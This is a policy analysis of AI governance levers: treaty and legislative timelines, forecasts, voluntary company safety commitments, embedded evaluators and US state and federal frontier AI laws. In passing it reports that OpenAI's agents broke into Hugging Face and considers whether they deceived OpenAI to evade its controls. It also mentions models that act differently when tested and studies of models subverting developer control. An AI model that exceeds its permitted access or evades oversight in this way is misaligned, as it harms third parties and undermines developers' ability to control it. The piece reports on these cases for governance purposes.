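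American, British and Soviet negotiators began discussing a nuclear test ban in 1958. In July 1963 they agreed on a partial ban in under two weeks, and the treaty was in force by October. They finished quickly once they narrowed the ban to exclude underground tests, for which the United States wanted inspections on Soviet soil.

Executive action can be faster still. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Officials dealt with a single company and relied on a power they said they already had, so they didn't wait for a legislature to vote. But members of both parties questioned the legal basis, a technology firm sued, and the Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month.

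All three cases drew on earlier work: a set of guidelines, five years of talks, and an existing legal power. A researcher can help to prepare a text or find an unused legal power before a crisis comes. If she does, the figure to use when comparing her lever with others is her expected wait for the crisis plus the time from crisis to effect.

### Choosing comparable cases and adjusting them

No past agreement closely resembles one on frontier AI, so it is safer to estimate from several groups of cases than from a single analogy. Strategic arms agreements between Washington and Moscow took 3.4 years on average from the start of formal talks to signature. Multilateral agreements since 1945 took 2.9 years from first written proposal to signature, and security agreements proposed by a great power took 3.2 years. The agreements that let the IAEA inspect richer non-nuclear states took much longer,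 averaging 9.4 years from when a state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to when its inspection agreement entered into force.

An average that gives the most weight to great powers' security agreements, and some to the inspection agreements, is about 4.5 years. Fear of a catastrophe could make governments negotiate faster than they did over missiles, but AI development is harder to check than a missile silo, and states have concluded fewer agreements since the end of the Cold War. For a US–China agreement that restricts dangerous training runs, four years is a defensible central estimate, with a range of perhaps two to eight.

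That period begins only when leaders are alarmed enough to negotiate seriously, so the estimate has to include the wait until then. In September 2026, they were not yet alarmed enough. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to restart official talks on AI. American officials wanted at least one dedicated round before Xi's visit in September, but AI ended up as one item in trade negotiations, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, said in the article that concrete joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis".

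The closest precedents for a federal law are the state statutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. A federal bill modelled on those laws would contain little that surprises the companies, which is one reason to expect less resistance than usual. A bill with demanding requirements could take longer to have effect. The same article reports that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier safeguards, and that these begin only in 2028.

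Suppose, with invented figures, that sponsors introduce a federal bill in January 2027. Congress takes 12 months to pass it, the duties apply six months later, and the responsible agency then needs nine months to hire staff and write its rules. A 25% allowance for delays in the 15 months after adoption adds almost four months. The total is 31 months, so enforcement begins in August 2029. Even if the bill passes, the chance that enforcement begins before the automated coder arrives is only a little above 40% by Halstead's forecast.

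### The efforts that failed

Averages drawn from successful treaties underestimate how long treaties take, because they leave out attempts that have not succeeded. States agreed in 1995 on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, but they still have no treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. The bias is worst for recent efforts, because only the quick ones have had time to finish.

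With invented figures again, suppose states begin ten efforts and four succeed, after two, three, four and seven years. The successes take four years on average. Three of the ten efforts take effect within four years, so the estimated chance that an eleventh will do the same is 30%. Counting only the four successes would overstate that chance as 75%.

She therefore needs to know the probability that the effort ever succeeds and the delay if it does. The probability is harder to find. There seems to be no good data set on how many treaty proposals countries eventually conclude. For American state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%. That is a rough guide at best, because many bills duplicate one another or have no serious backing, and a bill that fails one year may return, as SB 1047 did in a milder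 form. Doug Fiefia withdrew a Utah bill on AI safety protocols in 2026 and plans to bring it back in the next session, according to Keith.

### From a delay to a probability

The simplest model assumes that an effort which will eventually succeed has the same chance of doing so in any given month, however long it has already been running. If the median delay is *m* years, half of these efforts take effect in the first *m* years, half of the remainder in the next *m*, and so on. The chance of effect within *t* years is then

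1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

With a median of three years and a horizon of two, an effort that eventually succeeds has a 1 − 2^(−2/3) chance, or about 37%, of taking effect in time. If only 40% of such efforts ever succeed, the overall chance is 0.40 × 0.37, or about 15%. Someone who looked only at the one-year gap between the median and the deadline might guess a much higher figure.

The horizon is uncertain too. Suppose that the dangerous capability also has a constant chance of arriving in any given month, with a median of two years. An event with a median of *m* years happens at a rate of ln 2/*m* a year, which is about 0.23 for the lever and 0.35 for the capability. The probability that the lever comes first is its share of the combined rate, 0.23/0.58, or 40%. In general, if the lever's median is *m* and the capability's is *c*, the probability is *c*/(*c* + *m*), here 2/(2 + 3). This assumes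 that the effort eventually succeeds. If it has a 40% chance of ever succeeding, the probability that the lever comes first falls to 16%.

The calculation treats the two dates as independent, but they may not be. Rapid progress in AI might frighten legislators into acting sooner, which would improve the lever's chances when time is short. But it might also persuade a government that it is about to win a race and should not sign any agreement.

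### Minimum delays

Treaties and laws have a minimum delay before they take effect. Assuming a constant chance per month ignores this delay and implies that a treaty proposed today could bind developers next week. The Chemical Weapons Convention could not enter into force until at least two years after it opened for signature, however many states ratified it. Even SB 53 left three months between the governor's signature and the first duties. Legislatures also work in sessions, so a bill that misses one may be delayed by a year.

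If the median delay is still three years but nothing can happen in the first year, the median remaining delay after that year is two years. The table shows the effect by comparing the two models, using the same 40% chance of eventual success.

| Horizon | Constant chance from the start | No effect possible in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 0% |
| 2 years | 15% | 12% |
| 3 years | 20% | 20% |
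| 5 years | 27% | 30% |

The simple model is too optimistic at every horizon shorter than the median, and the error is largest for people with the least time. At horizons longer than the median, it is slightly too pessimistic.

The lever's chance of taking effect before the capability arrives changes less. The capability has a 71% chance of not arriving in the first year. If it hasn't arrived by then, both have a median of two more years and the lever has an even chance of coming first, so its overall chance is about 35%, compared with 40% before. If the capability can't arrive in the first year either and keeps its two-year median, the lever's chance is 33%. These figures again assume that the effort succeeds at some point. For most purposes, the probability that it succeeds at all deserves more attention than the exact shape of the delay.

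### Forecasts of laws and treaties

Forecasting sites can help check these estimates if the question matches the lever. In late July 2026, 820 forecasters gave a 21% chance that the United States would adopt an AI safety statute or executive order during the year, according to Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* explains that only a new requirement on private developers or deployers counts. A voluntary review of models would not qualify. Neither would the White House accord, which creates no regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Forecasts with a fixed deadline also become outdated quickly. If the chance per month is constant and no qualifying rule has appeared, a 21% chance with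 five months left falls to about 4% by 5 December.

Market prices need more caution. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a Kalshi market that stood at 32% in March, but that market also counts laws that only forbid certain uses of language models. On Polymarket, the price of a bet on an AI safety bill fell seven percentage points in a day, to 23%. Orrery's *The market moved* puts the trading volume at about $150, so one person could have caused the fall.

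The forecasts for a treaty between the United States and China are older and disagree with one another.

| Metaculus question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Apparently late 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Both countries are party to such a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both countries are party to such a treaty | August 2025 | 16% | 25% | Not given |

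The three rows come, in order, from Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) and *Forecasting AI Futures*. Signing a treaty is easier than becoming a party to it, which usually requires ratification, so the first row should be higher. But the forecasts were made at different times, so the difference in wording may explain only part of the gap. The August forecast came from 22 people. All three predate the 2026 summits, which may have made some agreement more likely without making a binding one much more likely.

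Taken at face value, a 16% chance of a treaty by 2030 is about 4% a year. Halstead forecasts that the automated coder will probably arrive by then. A researcher who accepts both forecasts should expect any treaty to come too late for that milestone unless negotiations speed up or the technology slows down.

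## What companies promise and how much of it they do

The speed of company commitments matters little if companies break them or promise only what they were already doing. The evidence on both points is patchy but good enough to plan with.

### The forms a commitment takes

In a frontier safety framework, a company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then describes the tests that would show a model has reached the threshold, and the safeguards the company must have in place before going further. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own, and four more later made the same promise. At least 12 of the 20 had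 published one by the end of 2025.

Companies usually make joint pledges to a government, but a company can also reach its own agreement with one. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements of this kind that let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before and after their public release.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a company's systems and practices. Bank supervisors are a precedent, since regulators sometimes place them inside banks to work alongside staff.

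An industry standards body defines what counts as doing a task properly. The main one in AI is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. It publishes technical reports on how to carry out a safety framework. These reports help companies that want to keep a vague promise, but they don't oblige any company to keep one.

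### Scores for the 2023 White House promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight promises from 15 AI companies, and Apple added its name in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test their models by attacking them, a practice known as red-teaming
- share information about risks
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
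- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- study risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change

Nobody set up a way to check whether companies kept their promises to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. For each company and indicator, two team members independently looked for evidence published by the company by 31 December 2024. The company got one point if the evidence was sufficient and zero otherwise. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

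| Score | Companies | In the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI | Yes |
| 80% | Anthropic | Yes |
| 77% | Google | Yes |
| 73% | Microsoft | Yes |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta | Yes |
| 53% | IBM | No |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce | No |
| 43% | Cohere | No |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | No |
| 13% | Apple | No |

The average score was 53%. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, a high score reflects which companies signed early more than how signing changed them.

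Marking AI-generated content scored highest, at 92%. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and many of those passed without doing anything, but the eight that did make such models still averaged 84%. The security of model weights scored lowest, at 17%. Eleven companies got no points for it, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) got two out of three points. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, it can't exceed 21%. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws scored second lowest, at 34%.

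The individual indicators are more useful to a researcher than the totals. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information about risks with the government, and only those two had red-teamed for every risk listed in the commitments. This is what one would expect if companies mostly keep the promises that already suit them.

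The scores can understate or overstate what companies do. Only one of the eight promises was a promise to publish, yet a company with excellent but secret protection against insider theft would get a zero for that protection, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. But the scorers were lenient where the wording was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation. The scores also don't show what a company would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they did for each promise, partly so that outsiders can judge this.

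In a broader assessment in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, also gave companies low grades for safety. The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and none of the seven companies assessed got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people.

### The accord of September 2026

The accord's full title is *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) lists the people who signed it alongside Trump: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 promises, did not sign. Trump published the short text on Truth Social, and The Western Journal's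 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it.

| Layer | What each company promises | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | "Robust internal controls" on what models can do and how well aligned they are, in training and in use, and on hacking that nobody intended | Which capabilities are too dangerous, and what the company does on finding one |
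| Internal check | A team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
| Outside check | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and which standard applies |
| Board | An independent committee of directors that receives reports from all of the above | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

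The accord improves on the 2023 promises by adding an outside check and by covering training as well as release, which any measure against loss of control must do. But none of the four layers mentions protecting model weights, the promise that companies had given the least evidence of keeping.

The accord also sets no dates for the layers. The deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor comes from reporting on a meeting between officials and the signatories. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they didn't name a body to set them or a date for the first meeting. The accord has no penalties. NDTV Profit reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

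By early December, the accord had had few effects that anyone outside the companies could measure. The useful test will be whether all six companies have named an auditor by the end of the month, and on what terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have both presented their new arrangements with outside evaluators as part of keeping the accord.

### Embedded evaluators, two months on

Those arrangements began with a more demanding promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Their first job would be to verify that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. They would also report incidents and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produces them. Amodei called this access the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat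 Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give evaluators the same access.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a team from METR this kind of access. Reuters had reported that week that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic softened its position during the talks.

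OpenAI's announcement of 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements from the assessors' side.

| Assessor and company | Scope | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
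| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control | OpenAI picks the staff it can speak to, and must confirm what they say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
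| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of independent assessment. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, even though Altman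 had already promised them full access. His firing may make him a harsh judge, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR wanted.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to the accord. OpenAI is probably keeping that promise, because the accord asks only for an independent evaluator. The same four contracts can fall short of a harder promise, and a company under pressure will naturally point to the easier one. The contracts are still worth having, since OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell the public what it couldn't examine.

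Access alone doesn't produce a good assessment, and skilled investigators may be scarcer than access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

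Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another weak point. Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards yet for access, reporting or funding, and whoever drafts them now may influence later contracts.

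### Why a company breaks a promise it meant

Competition can lead companies to break a promise even if they all made it sincerely. Suppose two companies have promised to spend three months testing each new model before using it. Each can keep the promise or quietly skip the tests. The invented figures below show how good each outcome is for each company, with company A's figure first.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
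|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B keeps its promise, company A gets a payoff of 4 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 2 by breaking its own and 1 by keeping it. A does better by breaking its promise in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore break their promises and get 2, though each would get 3 if both kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

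A penalty can change the result if its expected value is more than 1 unit, which is what a company gains by breaking the accord whatever its rival does. The penalty therefore has to exceed 2 units if an evaluator catches half of all breaches, and 10 if it catches one in ten. The accord's only penalty is embarrassment, which won't be large if the public can't see the breach.

Companies also face this choice again with each new model, which gives them more reason to keep their promises. Let *w* be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one, and suppose that once one company breaks its promise, neither keeps it again. Keeping the promise is then worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. Breaking it is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping is at least as good when *w* is 0.5 or more. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the company gets 4 twice,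 and *w* has to be at least 0.71. Faster detection therefore makes promises more stable, even without fines.

Unfortunately, *w* is likely to fall when the promise matters most, because a company that expects the next model to decide the race has little reason to protect its future relations with rivals.

Some people dispute these payoffs. If the leaders of both companies believe that skipping the tests could cause a disaster, breaking the promise might be worth only 2.5 to a company whose rival keeps its promise. Each company then prefers to keep its promise as long as the other does. Amodei's hope of a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, is more plausible in this version, and reliable information about rivals may be enough to sustain it. He still thinks industry-wide coordination will need government support, partly because some forms of it raise legal problems, which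 a later section covers.

### How promises change between versions

A company that finds a promise burdensome can usually rewrite its policy instead of openly breaking the promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record of changes. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
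| September 2023 | Promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time models reached ASL-3 | First version |
| October 2024 | Redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards, without the duty to define the next level in advance | Weakened |
| March 2025 | Spelled out capabilities that would trigger more security, such as helping a moderately resourced state to develop chemical or biological weapons | Strengthened |
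| May 2025 | Set general thresholds for ASL-4, without the detailed warning tests; a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards followed within days | Original promise unmet |
| February 2026 | Made the promise to hold back without adequate safeguards depend partly on what rivals do; added regular risk reports, some with outside review | Conditional, with better reporting |

When Obsolete asked about the missing definition, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the later revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change only in a marked-up document linked from its list of versions. California's SB 53 has since made such changes easier to find.

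Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has said that the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This protects OpenAI from being the only company to keep a promise, but if every company adopts a similar clause, the least careful developer's safeguards can become the standard for all of them.

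A third kind of promise is hard to check. OpenAI pledged to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, said it had not done so, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later repeated the pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept the pledge, because they had no figures on how it used its chips.

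Companies sometimes have good reason to revise their safety policies. In 2023 nobody knew how to write good warning tests for models two generations ahead, and a policy that nobody could correct would soon have become useless. A change is more suspicious when it removes a requirement shortly before that requirement would become a burden to the company.

### What happened in the chemical industry

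AI companies' promises are too recent to show what self-regulation does over a decade, but the chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the industry lost public trust. In 1989 its main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. Members had to sign up, but at first there were no outside audits or explicit penalties.

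Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used factories' reports of toxic emissions to the US government from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies, allowing for differences in size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Membership didn't speed up their improvement, and if anything, members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members.

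King and Lenox explain this as opportunism. All members shared the good name of Responsible Care, so each could leave the expensive work to the others. The White House accord closely resembles Responsible Care, since it too followed frightening incidents and has no sanctions. But its six signatories can watch one another more easily than the members of a large trade association can, and toxic emissions don't measure everything Responsible Care was meant to achieve, such as preventing accidents. The association later made outside certification compulsory, which suggests that it too had come to see unchecked promises as inadequate.

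### What promises build quickly

Defenders of company commitments reply that compliance scores miss much of what the commitments achieve. To keep even a weak promise, a company has to hire staff, run tests and keep records, and they argue that the staff, results and records remain useful after the promise changes. In October 2024 Anthropic said it would set up an executive risk council and an in-house security team. By March 2025 it had done both, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

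The companies' records are more impressive. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), although no law required it. METR's (2026) review of the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI that automates research led to changes that METR expected to see in the public version. METR began its embedded work at Anthropic little more than a month after Amodei's pledge, whereas the annual audits that Illinois requires don't begin until 2028.

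This reply is largely right about speed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and considers company commitments the weakest in design. It still includes them because they are the "actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems". It also warns that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem of models that behave differently when tested.

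Researchers have reason to ask companies for specific commitments, because a general promise to "develop responsibly" produces almost nothing that outlasts it. A promise to give a named evaluator six desks, access to training records and the right to publish produces evidence within months, and legislators and diplomats can use that evidence even if the company later withdraws the access.

### A checklist for judging a commitment

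A commitment that fails either of the first two tests is hardly worth counting, because nobody could show that a company had broken it.

1. **Is the whole text public?** The White House chose to keep its framework for vetting frontier models secret, as Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports. Only a select group of companies knows what taking part involves.
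2. **Could an outsider name an act that would break it?** Obsolete could catch Anthropic's change of course because the original promise was specific. It is hard to catch a company without "robust" controls.
3. **Does it fit the companies that signed it?** In 2023, companies that mostly don't develop models promised to protect model weights. The promise should also cover models that a company uses only internally.
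4. **What must exist, and by what date?** A finished report is a better milestone than a signed contract.
5. **Who checks, and who chooses and pays them?** The checker should be able to interview staff in private and publish a bad finding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication, which is reasonable if the delay has a fixed limit.
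6. **What does the company lose by breaking it?** The answer may be customers, staff or a court case. If it is only a day of bad press, the promise will probably hold only while it is cheap.
7. **Can the company relax it if a rival does?** If so, the text should set out what evidence about the rival it needs, and who judges that evidence.
8. **How can the company change it?** It should have to give notice and reasons before a change takes effect.
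9. **Would the company have done it anyway?** Comparing its practice before and after it signed gives a rough answer. If nothing changed, the commitment has no depth, however well the company keeps it.

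## What national and state law can require and enforce

Unlike most company commitments, a law can impose a duty that the company can't drop and a penalty for breaching it. Whether it does so in practice depends on its wording, the regulator and whether the law survives opposition.

### What the laws demand

The three American state laws on frontier AI are very similar. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place their main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Those developers must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, report on each new model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in models they use internally.

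None of the three laws bans a model or sets a limit on acceptable risk. A developer could lawfully release a dangerous model if its own framework allowed the release and the developer described the risk honestly. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes an emerging national standard in the three laws that concerns disclosure more than limits on development.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to the firms that build on them, and address copyright, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Under Article 55, these providers must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe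 va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. A duty to reduce a risk demands more than a duty to describe it, but the Commission and the courts have yet to settle how much reduction is enough.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | None in the act itself | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
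| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in California | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | As in New York |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill of July 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | 72 hours | Yearly, plus six-monthly assessments of the very largest | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

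The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to stolen model weights. On a plain reading, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would count only if OpenAI's agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition. A government that wants early warning of a catastrophe needs this wider definition, because the useful warnings come from incidents in which nobody is hurt.

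Revenue thresholds leave another gap. A company could spend billions of dollars on a secret project to build superintelligence, sell nothing, and fall below the thresholds of $500 million in the states and $50 million in the federal bill. It would still have to report incidents, but it wouldn't have to write a framework or let in an auditor. Legislators chose these thresholds to spare small firms. A researcher worried about loss of control inside a laboratory might ask them to add a test based on spending alone.

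China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, but they mainly concern public services and the content those services produce. The Interim Measures for generative AI require providers to keep illegal content out of their output. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also register their algorithms and complete a security assessment. A separate binding rule has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that a developer uses only internally. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, is closer in subject to the American frontier laws. It covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but it is guidance and carries no penalty. China's reputation for strict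 AI regulation is therefore weak evidence that its developers face binding limits on the most dangerous capabilities.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would write much of existing state law into federal law and add powers that no state has claimed. In the July text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, duties grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must report critical incidents and publish a report on each new model. A large developer must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a federal licence.

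The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike the state laws, it sets a substantive standard, but the standard is loose, because a company that expects its next model to cure diseases could use that expectation to justify a great deal of risk.

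An IVO would have to cover models in internal use and send its findings to the government and the company at the same time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

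The same section would make such an order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would replace improvised action with a legal procedure. If the bill had been law in June 2026 and officials had based that month's export controls on such a risk, Anthropic could have asked a court to set them aside.

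In exchange, the July text would take power from the states. Section 9 would bar them from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the clause targets. The word "new" is ambiguous because it could refer to duties that states create after the act or to any duty that goes beyond it. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) presents the clause as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

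On 19 November 2026 Trahan instead proposed floor preemption, under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

A federal floor is hard to apply when state and federal laws are each stricter in different respects. Illinois identifies large developers by revenue alone, whereas the federal bill also uses spending, so each would cover some companies that the other misses. Illinois can impose a larger fine for a repeat violation, but the federal fine would grow every day. Broadband Breakfast lists who would decide whether a state law is "more protective" as an open question. If courts compared whole laws, one weak clause might cause a strong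 state law to be preempted. Comparing them duty by duty would be safer for the states, but companies would still face much of the patchwork of state rules that they want Congress to remove. At a panel that Keith covered, Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, suggested a simpler approach in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to ordinary conflict preemption, under which a state rule yields only where it conflicts with federal law.

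### Who would do the checking

A regulator needs people who can read a safety evaluation and judge whether the tests were good. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in Illinois they go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Both emergency agencies mainly respond to disasters, so they will probably have to hire or borrow machine learning experts. The Illinois law does provide money for its administration by charging developers fees, according to the local station Rewind 93.5.

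Lack of information can limit a regulator as much as lack of staff. Illinois lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from an audit report before they send it to the state, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. The state then has to rely on the company's judgement about what to remove. The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials the full IVO reports on request.

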